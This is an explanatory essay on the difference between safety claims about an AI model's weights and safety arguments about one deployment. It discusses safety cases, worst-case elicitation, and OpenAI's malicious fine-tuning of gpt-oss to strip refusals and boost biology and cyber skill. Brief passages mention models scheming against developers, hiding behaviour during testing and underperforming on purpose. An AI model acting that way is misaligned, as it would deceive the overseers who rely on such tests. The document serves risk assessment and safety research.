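# Safety claims about an AI model's weights and safety arguments about one deployment

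## What does each kind of argument claim?

A developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model can argue for its safety in two ways. A weights-level claim is that no one with a stated budget could use the trained model to cause serious harm, however they used or retrained it. A deployment-specific argument is that the model is safe in one setting, with particular safeguards, access rules and security. The difference matters most when a developer is considering publishing a model for download, because people could then use it in settings that the developer did not choose and to which the deployment-specific argument does not apply.

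### Weights, systems and deployments

The AI models discussed here are large networks of simple computing units, and a model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units act on one another. Training adjusts these numbers on many examples until the model performs well (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The finished model is in effect a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it, or fine-tune it by training it a little further on examples they choose.

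Most users interact with a system rather than directly with the weights. Bengio and colleagues define a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window. These components may include scaffolding, which is software that helps a model with certain tasks, for example by giving it a calculator or a web browser. A system usually also has safeguards, which are measures that prevent misuse. Some safeguards are part of the weights, as when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Others are outside the model, such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and staff who investigate suspicious use.

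*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts any release of a system to certain users, and any application of it to real-world tasks, as deployment. A company may let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) while keeping the weights on its own servers, use the model only among its own staff, or publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that publishing the weights is irreversible, whereas a company with a closed model can still open it later.

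Safety arguments also depend on the difference between capability, what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, and propensity, what it tends to do in a given setting. A tester who asks for a weapon recipe and gets a refusal learns something about the model's propensity but very little about its capability. To measure capability, the tester has to elicit it by trying many prompts, adding tools, allowing more computation or fine-tuning the model. Testers may use a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow requests without refusing. Worst-case elicitation imitates the most capable adversary the developer wants the claim to cover, so it includes malicious fine-tuning, which is further training that removes refusals or raises the model's skill in a harmful field. A model's scores can differ considerably before and after the developer adds safeguards. *AI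 Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies publish both sets, because either alone can mislead.

### What a safety case contains

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that people can use a system for a stated purpose at an acceptable level of risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to formally adopt the practice, in 1965. It spread as accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt the older approach, in which a company showed only that its product followed the design rules. Reviewers of a safety case presume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Practitioners mostly think the method works, though Buhl and colleagues concede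 that there is little empirical evidence for it and that critics see a risk of false assurance.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and they sketch one for an imaginary system. Its scope covers a network of one trillion parameters (the individual numbers among the weights), which anyone with a free account can use through an API. An AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. Under the scope's expiry rule, the developer must write a new case once real improvements exceed a buffer. The buffer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, and for further training with over 10% of the computation used for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

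The argument starts with a broad claim and works down to test results. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a novice produce a pathogen. No single test settles that, so the developer argues that a novice would need help with certain laboratory steps, and that a model that fails a set of questions about those steps could not give that help. The model's failure on those questions is the evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an argument of this form for cyberattacks. It states the assumption each step needs, which in the pathogen example would be that the questions resemble the real laboratory work. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a step might fail.

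The scope of a safety claim is harder to define for an AI system than for a reactor or an aircraft. Traditional safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes, but the risk from an AI system changes with fine-tuning, scaffolding and the context of use. For example, Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its scaffolds, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant particular teams or all of Google, which has about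 185,000 employees. If DeepMind's finding covers the model with its guardrails, it does not apply when someone runs the model without them.

A worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is a deployment-specific argument with a much clearer boundary. A company named RobotCorp uses a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 and treats the agent as supplied as part of the environment. RobotCorp relies on the agent in its safety case but does not vouch for it, and assures "the configured instance, and not the model".

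The scope of a safety case also includes the period it covers. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for building their cases around the moment of release, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from the first design until the system is retired. The criticism is fair, but an open-weight developer can only partly address it. The developer can revise its case after release, but it cannot take the model offline if the revised case no longer shows that the model is safe. Goemans and colleagues therefore expect a case for an open release to need more foresight at the start.

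### Four types of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments into four types and explains them through the example of why a robber will not steal a diamond. Buhl and colleagues adopt the same four types.

- Inability: the developer argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as a robber who is still an infant could not steal the diamond.
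- Control: the developer argues that the system could not cause a catastrophe given the measures around it, because the robber is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the developer argues that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, because this robber does not steal.
- Deference: the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe, as one might take the word of the head of a security firm.

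Inability is the natural basis for a claim about a model's weights. Clymer and colleagues require it to hold even if the model is running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources, and they have testers fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks before concluding that it cannot do them. Control arguments apply to particular deployments. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the controls, so Clymer and colleagues list secure weights as a prerequisite. They list the same prerequisite for trustworthiness arguments, which makes sense because a thief could try to train the good behaviour away. A deference argument covers whatever the adviser's judgement covers, which may be one deployment or many.

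Inability arguments are defined as claims about a model's weights, but in practice some also depend on how the model is deployed. A model's capabilities may grow after release, through better scaffolding or further training. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer could monitor this progress and withdraw the model if it became dangerous, but they note that this works only while the weights are secure. An inability argument that relies on this plan is therefore specific to one deployment. A developer who wants to make the claim about the weights themselves has to leave a safety margin instead, large enough to cover the improvements that others will make.

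Inability was also the easiest case to make while models were weak. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that the cleanest argument that models at the time would not cause a catastrophe was probably that they lacked the capability. It also sketched what developers might argue once they could no longer rule out that capability. Developers reached that point quickly for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

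### The two claims in symbols

Let w be the weights of a model, d a deployment and a an adversary. Write R(w, d, a) for the risk: the probability, over a stated period, that a causes harm of a stated severity with w, or with anything a can train from w, under the conditions of d. Ordinary use with no attacker counts as an adversary with a budget of zero, so harm that begins with the model itself falls under the same symbol. Let τ be the highest risk that the decision-maker accepts. The weights-level claim is then:

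R(w, d, a) ≤ τ, for every deployment d in a set D and every adversary a within budget B.

For a deployment-specific argument, fix one deployment d₀ and list the premises P₁ to Pₙ on which it depends. P₁ might be that the weights stay on the company's servers, P₂ that a classifier blocks nearly all dangerous requests, P₃ that staff close abusive accounts within a day. The premises also say which adversaries the developer expects. Write R(w, d₀) for the highest risk from any of them. The argument is a conditional:

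If P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ all hold, then R(w, d₀) ≤ τ.

The weights-level claim implies the deployment-specific one if d₀ lies in D, the expected adversaries fall within B, and both use the same harm, period and threshold. This follows because a statement about every member of D is true of d₀. The premises are then unnecessary, since the risk in d₀ stays at or below τ whether they hold or not. This makes the weights-level claim worth the effort of establishing it. If a thief copies the weights, P₁ fails and the model is in a new deployment, d₁. The weights-level claim still bounds the risk if d₁ lies in D and the thief's budget is within B. The deployment-specific conditional remains true, but it doesn't bound the risk from the stolen copy.

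Low risk in d₀ does not imply low risk in every deployment in D. The risk in d₀ may be low entirely because of the classifier and the locked server, which are not part of the weights. Even if a developer made sound arguments for a hundred deployments, the risk could still be high in another, unless those hundred were all of D.

Nobody can drop D and B and claim safety in "any deployment" without limit. An adversary with an unlimited budget could train w into a dangerous model even if w began as random numbers, so the unlimited claim would be false of all weights alike. When Clymer and colleagues write "any realistic setting", the word "realistic" stands in for a set and a budget that the developer still has to spell out. The buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, with its year of scaffolding gains and its share of the pre-training computation, is one way to do it. (Some researchers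 doubt that a model can be safe or unsafe apart from its use. The formula does not require that it can, since every risk in it is the risk of a model in some deployment.)

B should be set by the most capable actors who can get the weights, rather than the most numerous. Tse and colleagues distinguish four tiers of actor. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers have one powerful machine and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors match the model developer's own team in money, data and expertise. An open release reaches all four tiers, and a strong team can strip the safeguards and republish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues therefore assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, but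 allow a proprietary model to be judged as the provider runs it. In the terms used here, they ask for a weights-level claim before an open release and accept a deployment-specific argument for a closed one.

### The invented model M

In an invented example, model M has one trillion parameters. Its developer measures dangerous capability on a scale with a danger threshold of 50, and has reason to think that the risk stays at or below τ throughout D if a model scores below 50. After worst-case elicitation within budget B, M scores 40 in biology and 70 in cyber.

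In biology, the developer can make a weights-level claim based on inability, because even an adversary who removes every refusal and retrains M within budget B gets a score of only 40. This claim is only as reliable as the test behind it, since an adversary who got ten points more out of M than the testers did would bring it to the threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research needs, reports that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering.

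M's score of 70 in cyber rules out the inability argument there, but it does not prove that the risk exceeds τ, because the risk also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. The developer can still offer M through an API and argue that the classifier, the account checks and the security of the weights together keep the risk at or below τ. If those premises hold and the reasoning is sound, M is safe enough in that deployment. This conclusion does not cover the same weights on a stranger's computer, where the worst-case score is still 70 and the safeguards are gone. If D includes that computer and the risk there exceeds τ, M is a counterexample to the converse above.

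Publishing M's weights releases its biology and cyber skills together, because M is one file. A weights-level case for an open release has to succeed in every field that matters, so the cyber result of 70 blocks it despite the biology result of 40. The biology result is still useful to a developer who keeps M behind an API. That developer needs no biology filter to stay within τ, and if someone steals the weights, the emergency is limited to cyber.

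## Can safety be a property of a model?

A weights-level claim describes safety as something a model has or lacks, whatever people use it for. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends to a large extent on where and how people deploy a model, so, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by looking at the model alone. If they are right, developers should mostly make safety arguments about deployments.

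### The missing context

Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline on the reader's current project and ask the reader to click a link. The text itself can be harmless because the malicious content is on the linked page, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would rule out marketing and many other ordinary uses.

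Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology and disinformation. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask concern synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarize true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. Neither case requires a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. Developers might one day fix jailbreaks, but that wouldn't stop this kind of misuse, because a request for something like an ordinary email doesn't break any rule the developer trained into the model.

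They conclude that most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also expect monitoring to work better than refusal. An analyst investigating an account can look at hundreds of queries together, and sometimes at the finished attack, whereas a refusal has to be decided one query at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about misuse, which they take to include students cheating on homework as well as crime. They think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes). They accept that it makes sense to study the model when the concern is that people will rely on wrong legal or medical advice. They also make exceptions for some kinds of misuse, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with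 them.

Within that scope the argument is largely sound, but it is an argument against relying on refusals. To refuse well, a model has to separate good requests from bad ones, and it often lacks the information to do so. A model that is too weak to guide a novice through growing a virus does not need that information, because it fails at the task whoever is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for such findings about capability. They want red teams, testers who play attackers, to give early warning when models become able to automate a whole cyberattack, from scanning social media profiles to hiding the traces. They would have third parties do this work, because a developer that built a powerful attack tool from its own model would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to attackers.

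The phishing example also assumes that the attacker uses the model only to write the email. If an AI agent carries out the whole attack, the model also handles the fake login page and the stolen passwords, and a developer could train it to stop when it encounters them. The attacker could hide the purpose of the work by dividing it among separate sessions, but that takes more effort and skill.

### Where developers should intervene

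Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied to them in May 2024 in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with several of their points but argues that some safety interventions belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the deployment. He writes that finding the right level takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding one level or the other do not help.

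Narayanan and Kapoor come close to conceding this in a footnote. They had listed intimate images made without consent among the exceptions to their rule. A reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented, so the example fits the rule. They withdrew it, but they still think that refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails. A developer can therefore train a model to refuse usefully even when it lacks the relevant context, provided that users lose little when it refuses the whole class of requests.

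That condition is easy to write down. Suppose that a share p of the requests in some class are malicious, that answering a malicious request does harm H on average, and that answering a legitimate one brings benefit L. Refusing the whole class is better than answering it when:

pH > (1 − p)L

Let H be the harm that answering a malicious request adds to what the attacker could have done anyway, and L the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Suppose one email request in 1,000 is malicious and H is 100 times L. Answering then causes an average harm of 0.1L per request and a benefit of almost L, so the model should write emails. Now suppose only one request in 10,000 for a method of making a virus more contagious is malicious, but H is a million times L. Answering then causes an average harm of 100L per request, so the model should refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information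 on creating pathogens was already easy to find online and that the hard parts were getting the materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the pathogen. Their disagreement with people who want models to refuse such requests is therefore partly about the size of H, which is an empirical question.

O'Keefe is right that developers should sometimes intervene in the model, but changing the weights does not necessarily support a safety claim about them. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on open-weight models and biological risk, points out that a safeguard on such a model has to be in the weights, where further training can weaken it. Training a model to refuse requests may therefore be well worth doing when the model is behind an API, but still give little protection once the weights are public.

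A provider can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers verify their users and give certain answers only to verified ones, so a virologist could get help that a stranger could not. The proposal is high-level, and it needs a provider between the user and the model, which is missing when someone runs an open-weight model at home.

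### The safety engineers' objection

Safety engineers have a broader objection, which covers accidents as well as misuse. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". On this definition, safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, including other software, equipment, people and even staff shortages. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that the harm from an unsafe action depends on context. Their *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance.

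McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the traditional approach downstream safety. Engineers assess a self-driving car, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. Upstream safety is the usual concern of frontier AI developers, who ask whether a model, whatever its application, could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to join the two. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. In their safety case, an argument about the model supports an argument about the system, which supports an ethical argument. One of their examples is a model that recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can cause serious harm. Clinicians had made large changes in 3% of cases,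 but the model recommended them in 35%. The researchers adjusted the model's inputs and penalized large dose changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8% on the same cases. O'Keefe defends this kind of intervention in the model, but the researchers needed to know about intensive care to see that it was necessary.

General-purpose models make this kind of analysis much harder. Habli explains that their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A company that builds a product on such a model knows the purpose, but it often lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. Feakins and colleagues treat a passed test as only one part of the case for safety, because aircraft are made safe by engineering decisions throughout their development. A safety claim about a model's weights that rests on test results alone would not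 meet that standard.

Some researchers go further and argue that no one can call a model safe until its developer has specified its safe uses and verified it against a standard for them. An inspector can test a ladder against its maximum load, but a language model usually has no equivalent specification. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written when chatbots such as Bard had just reached the public, calls general models intractable to evaluate because they have so many possible applications. It proposes that developers define the conditions under which a system should operate, as makers of self-driving cars do.

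This is a good rule about what developers may claim, but it is less informative about the models themselves, because a model without a specification may still be harmless. A weights-level claim specifies a harm, a budget and a period rather than a list of approved uses, so it also covers uses that the developer never thought of.

Habli and colleagues allow for part of such a claim. They write that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own, since someone must also have the intention and the resources. But some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during testing, worry them in every context. They compare these to a common cause failure, a single fault that can disable many parts of a system at once. They would have developers establish with high confidence that a model does not show such behaviours, and then assess the risk once the deployment is known, rather than label the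 behaviours themselves safe or unsafe.

### Capability, propensity and harm

Much of the dispute arises because people use "safe" for claims about capability, propensity and harm, which depend on the setting to different degrees.

Capability depends mostly on the weights and the tools around them. Giving a model better information might change what it can do, but copying it to another server does not. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models on multiple-choice radiology questions. It found that deployment conditions, such as whether a model received relevant evidence with the question, affected accuracy, high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence more than the model family did. The condition with the best results was artificial, because people who knew the correct answers had written the evidence. Even so, a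 developer who claims that a model cannot do something has to say which tools and information it had.

Propensity depends more on the setting. For example, the model in the radiology study could be more or less prone to overconfidence in different conditions. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) points out that most evaluations of capability and propensity leave out who the user is and what the user wants, and that benchmark scores often fail to predict how a system performs in use. A developer can report that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests in a test, but to claim the same rate for every deployment, the developer would have to show that it holds under new instructions, with new users and after retraining.

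Harm also depends on attackers, defences and what other models are available. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, but not states, to create biological weapons. The same capability can therefore help some attackers much more than others. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* expects deaths from bioterrorism to rise with AI capability, but argues that much better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could reduce the risk. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* says that controls on DNA synthesis, equipment and materials plausibly depend much less on whether models are open or closed.

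The harm a model adds can vary widely while its weights stay the same. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. The model adds 10 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 0.009 expected epidemics a year. If DNA screening stops nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the model adds only 0.0009. If the groups can already download an equally helpful model, the new one adds nothing, which is why some people would judge a release by its marginal risk.

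### The claim that survives

A developer can still make a weights-level claim if it separates what the model can do from what the world can withstand. Let C(w, B, t) be the highest score on some dangerous task that an adversary with budget B could get out of weights w using the methods available at date t. Let k(s) be the score at which the risk would exceed the accepted level τ when the world is in state s, with its particular attackers, defences and other models. The claim is then:

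C(w, B, t) < k(s), for every date t in a stated period and every state s that the developer expects in it.

The left side is a claim about capability, and testers can gather evidence for it without knowing who will use the model. The right side is the link from capability to harm, and it needs evidence about the world. In the invented example of model M, the biology score of 40 was an estimate of C, and the danger threshold of 50 was k. If better tools later raise C to 46 and cheaper laboratory services lower k to 45, the claim becomes false even though nobody has changed the weights. Better DNA screening could raise k and make the claim true again.

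The developer therefore has to date the claim and state its assumptions about the world. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* recommends that any safety case record how the system can change over the period the case covers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, so this record matters more for AI than for aircraft software.

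Such a claim also covers only the dangerous tasks that the developer names. It could cover help with making a pathogen if the model is weak enough at the necessary steps, but not phishing, because any model that writes good emails has the capability a phisher needs. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about biology still applies, since a model too weak to help a bioterrorist may also be of little use to an honest bioengineer.

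## How can one show that a model lacks a capability under any use?

To show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to show that C(w, B, t), the highest score an adversary with budget B could get out of weights w at date t, is below the danger threshold k. Testers cannot observe C directly. They observe S, the best score they reached themselves, which proves only that:

S ≤ C(w, B, t)

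If the score that testers obtain, S, is above the threshold k, the model has the capability. A low S is harder to interpret, because the model may be weak or the testers may have missed a better method. Worst-case elicitation is meant to bring S close to C, the highest score that any method could get from the model.

### How testers look for the worst case

Testers first choose an adversary and a budget. Many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but highly motivated malicious actors may have both. The adversary determines how much testing is enough. Goemans and colleagues accept limited elicitation for a claim about unsophisticated attackers, but want testers to use the best known methods when the claim covers sophisticated ones.

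The testers then fine-tune the model until it stops refusing unsafe requests. They run a general test of science or reasoning before and after the fine-tuning to check that it has not made the model worse at other tasks.

Next they train the model on tasks from the harmful field that resemble the dangerous ones. They keep the final test questions out of the training data, so that a high score reflects skill rather than memory. They also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and more computation, for example by letting it attempt each task many times.

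Finally, they run proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous activity, and compare the scores with a threshold and a baseline. Developers often derive the threshold from the scores of human experts. The baseline is the score of models that people can already use, so it helps show how much capability a release would add.

Suppose that model M scored 3 in biology as released, because it refused most questions. It scored 30 after testers removed the refusals, 37 after they also trained it in biology, and 40 after they also gave it a browser. The shrinking gains suggest that C is not far above 40, but a method that nobody tried might still raise the score much further.

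### From a test score to a claim about risk

A score of 40 measures only performance on a test, so a developer has to add several claims before it supports a conclusion about risk. The template by Goemans and colleagues sets out these claims for cyberattacks. Its main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. Each step in the argument depends on a side-claim that the developer must also defend.

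The evidence comes from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a prepared computer system and find a hidden string of text. In the template's example, the model fails to score above a cybersecurity apprentice, one tier up from a technical non-expert, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. To conclude that the model is unable to do these tasks, the developer needs the side-claim that elicitation was sufficient. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep revising prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolding until the effort brings diminishing returns, and to stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. Independent reviewers should then read the records of individual runs. Even this could fall short, because a state might train the model on a private database of vulnerabilities that the evaluators don't have. A cautious threshold gives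 some protection. (The model might also underperform on purpose, which would require different tests.)

The developer must next connect the tasks to a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. The template's example is a technical non-expert who uses the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The side-claim is that the proxy tasks are representative, meaning that a model that fails them could not give this attacker meaningful help. The developer must also know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search, or the threshold has no clear meaning. Experiments with volunteers can supply these figures, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on.

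In a human uplift experiment, people try to complete tasks by chatting with the model, while in an automated test the model works as an agent with its own tools. A developer who ran only human uplift experiments could underestimate the risk, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker would be with a chat window.

To extend the argument from one risk model to all conventional cyberattacks, the developer needs the side-claim that its list of risk models is complete. As a shortcut, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They think an AI model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. This is plausible for attacks that differ only in difficulty, but a model could save skilled attackers a great deal of labour without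 turning a novice into an apprentice. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to carry out more operations. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that future work should cover the scale and frequency of attacks as well as the attacker's skill.

The last step extends the claim from conventional attacks to new kinds of attack, which nobody can test in advance. The template relies on the developer to monitor for such attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline if necessary. An open-weight developer cannot take the system offline, and Goemans and colleagues list harm from open models among the ways this step could fail. Their template therefore combines an argument about the weights, which covers conventional attacks, with an argument about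 a specific deployment for new ones.

Since a developer needs all these claims to be true together, small doubts about each add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated the effect for a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. If the components are independent and the argument needs every one, the confidence c in each must satisfy:

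c⁷ ≥ 0.95, so c ≥ 0.993

The developer would need to be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If they were 95% sure of each, they would be only about 70% sure of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues caution that this result depends on the argument's structure, and that making several different arguments for the same claim might help. Still, it would be hard to be 99.3% sure that a set of puzzles represents attacks on a power grid, and the fragment is only part of the case.

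### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran a worst-case test before the company released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous there and a little more training was unlikely to make it much more capable.

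The threshold was the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below High in both fields, while it had treated a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was therefore probably also below High.

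The imagined adversary had technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. It could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build an equally good model from scratch. This limit is reasonable because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from downloading gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They had OpenAI's own training software, which few attackers could match.

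OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning, using data from OpenAI's research assistant Deep Research, and trained it on public and internal biology questions. Early experiments had shown the model was furthest behind experts at correcting faulty lab protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

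The comparison with experts gave mixed results. The baselines below come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Biology test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
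| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the baseline |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual expert | Below the baseline |

The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have mistaken refusal for inability. On Tacit Knowledge, the model did better than a strong individual expert but worse than the experts' most common answers, so whether it reached "expert level" depends on which baseline is used.

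Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below o3 on the other three tests. Wallace and colleagues also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology, on four further tests. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included agent tasks and attempts by human testers to get harmful help. OpenAI reports that the model remained below o3 in overall reliability and depth in this assessment.

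In cyber, the training had much less effect. Wallace and colleagues gave the model a terminal with standard security tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites with solutions. The model's score on that test rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the final score was three percentage points below o3's. The testers also tested models on five simulated networks that required longer attacks, and no model completed any of them without hints.

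The fine-tuning probably helped less on the cyber tasks because the obstacles were different. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, whereas the original model had never refused the cyber tasks. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. More training on security puzzles does little to fix these problems, but a better agent framework might help.

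Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions by a stronger model, and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four points. To estimate what sheer persistence would achieve, they fitted a formula for the share of challenges that the model solves at least once in n attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(n^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt, and α describes how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its failures, so extra attempts help less. If p were 5%, for example, reaching a 75% success rate would take 27 attempts when α is 1 but about 730 when α is 0.5. According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. An attacker searching public code for vulnerabilities on a private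 computer could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay hidden in someone else's network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Outside experts had also reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. For example, it added training data on correcting protocols and a new test of that skill with questions not available online.

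OpenAI rejected a recommendation to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it is an imperfect guide to real laboratory work. OpenAI said it kept the test because it gave a safety signal no other test did. The decision mattered because the biology conclusion depended heavily on the model's weakness at correcting protocols and its inability to read images. In the template's terms, OpenAI needed the side-claim that these were real bottlenecks for a novice. Some attackers could get around the model's inability to read images by using another model to describe them.

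### What the test left out

The study is good evidence that an attacker could not easily turn gpt-oss into a High-capability model with the methods of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about C, the true worst case, which Wallace and colleagues say they may have underestimated for several reasons. Their training sets were small and had gaps. For example, they contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Their agent frameworks were simple, although earlier studies had found that dividing work among several agents can improve results. They did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI describes the cyber scores as probable lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially.

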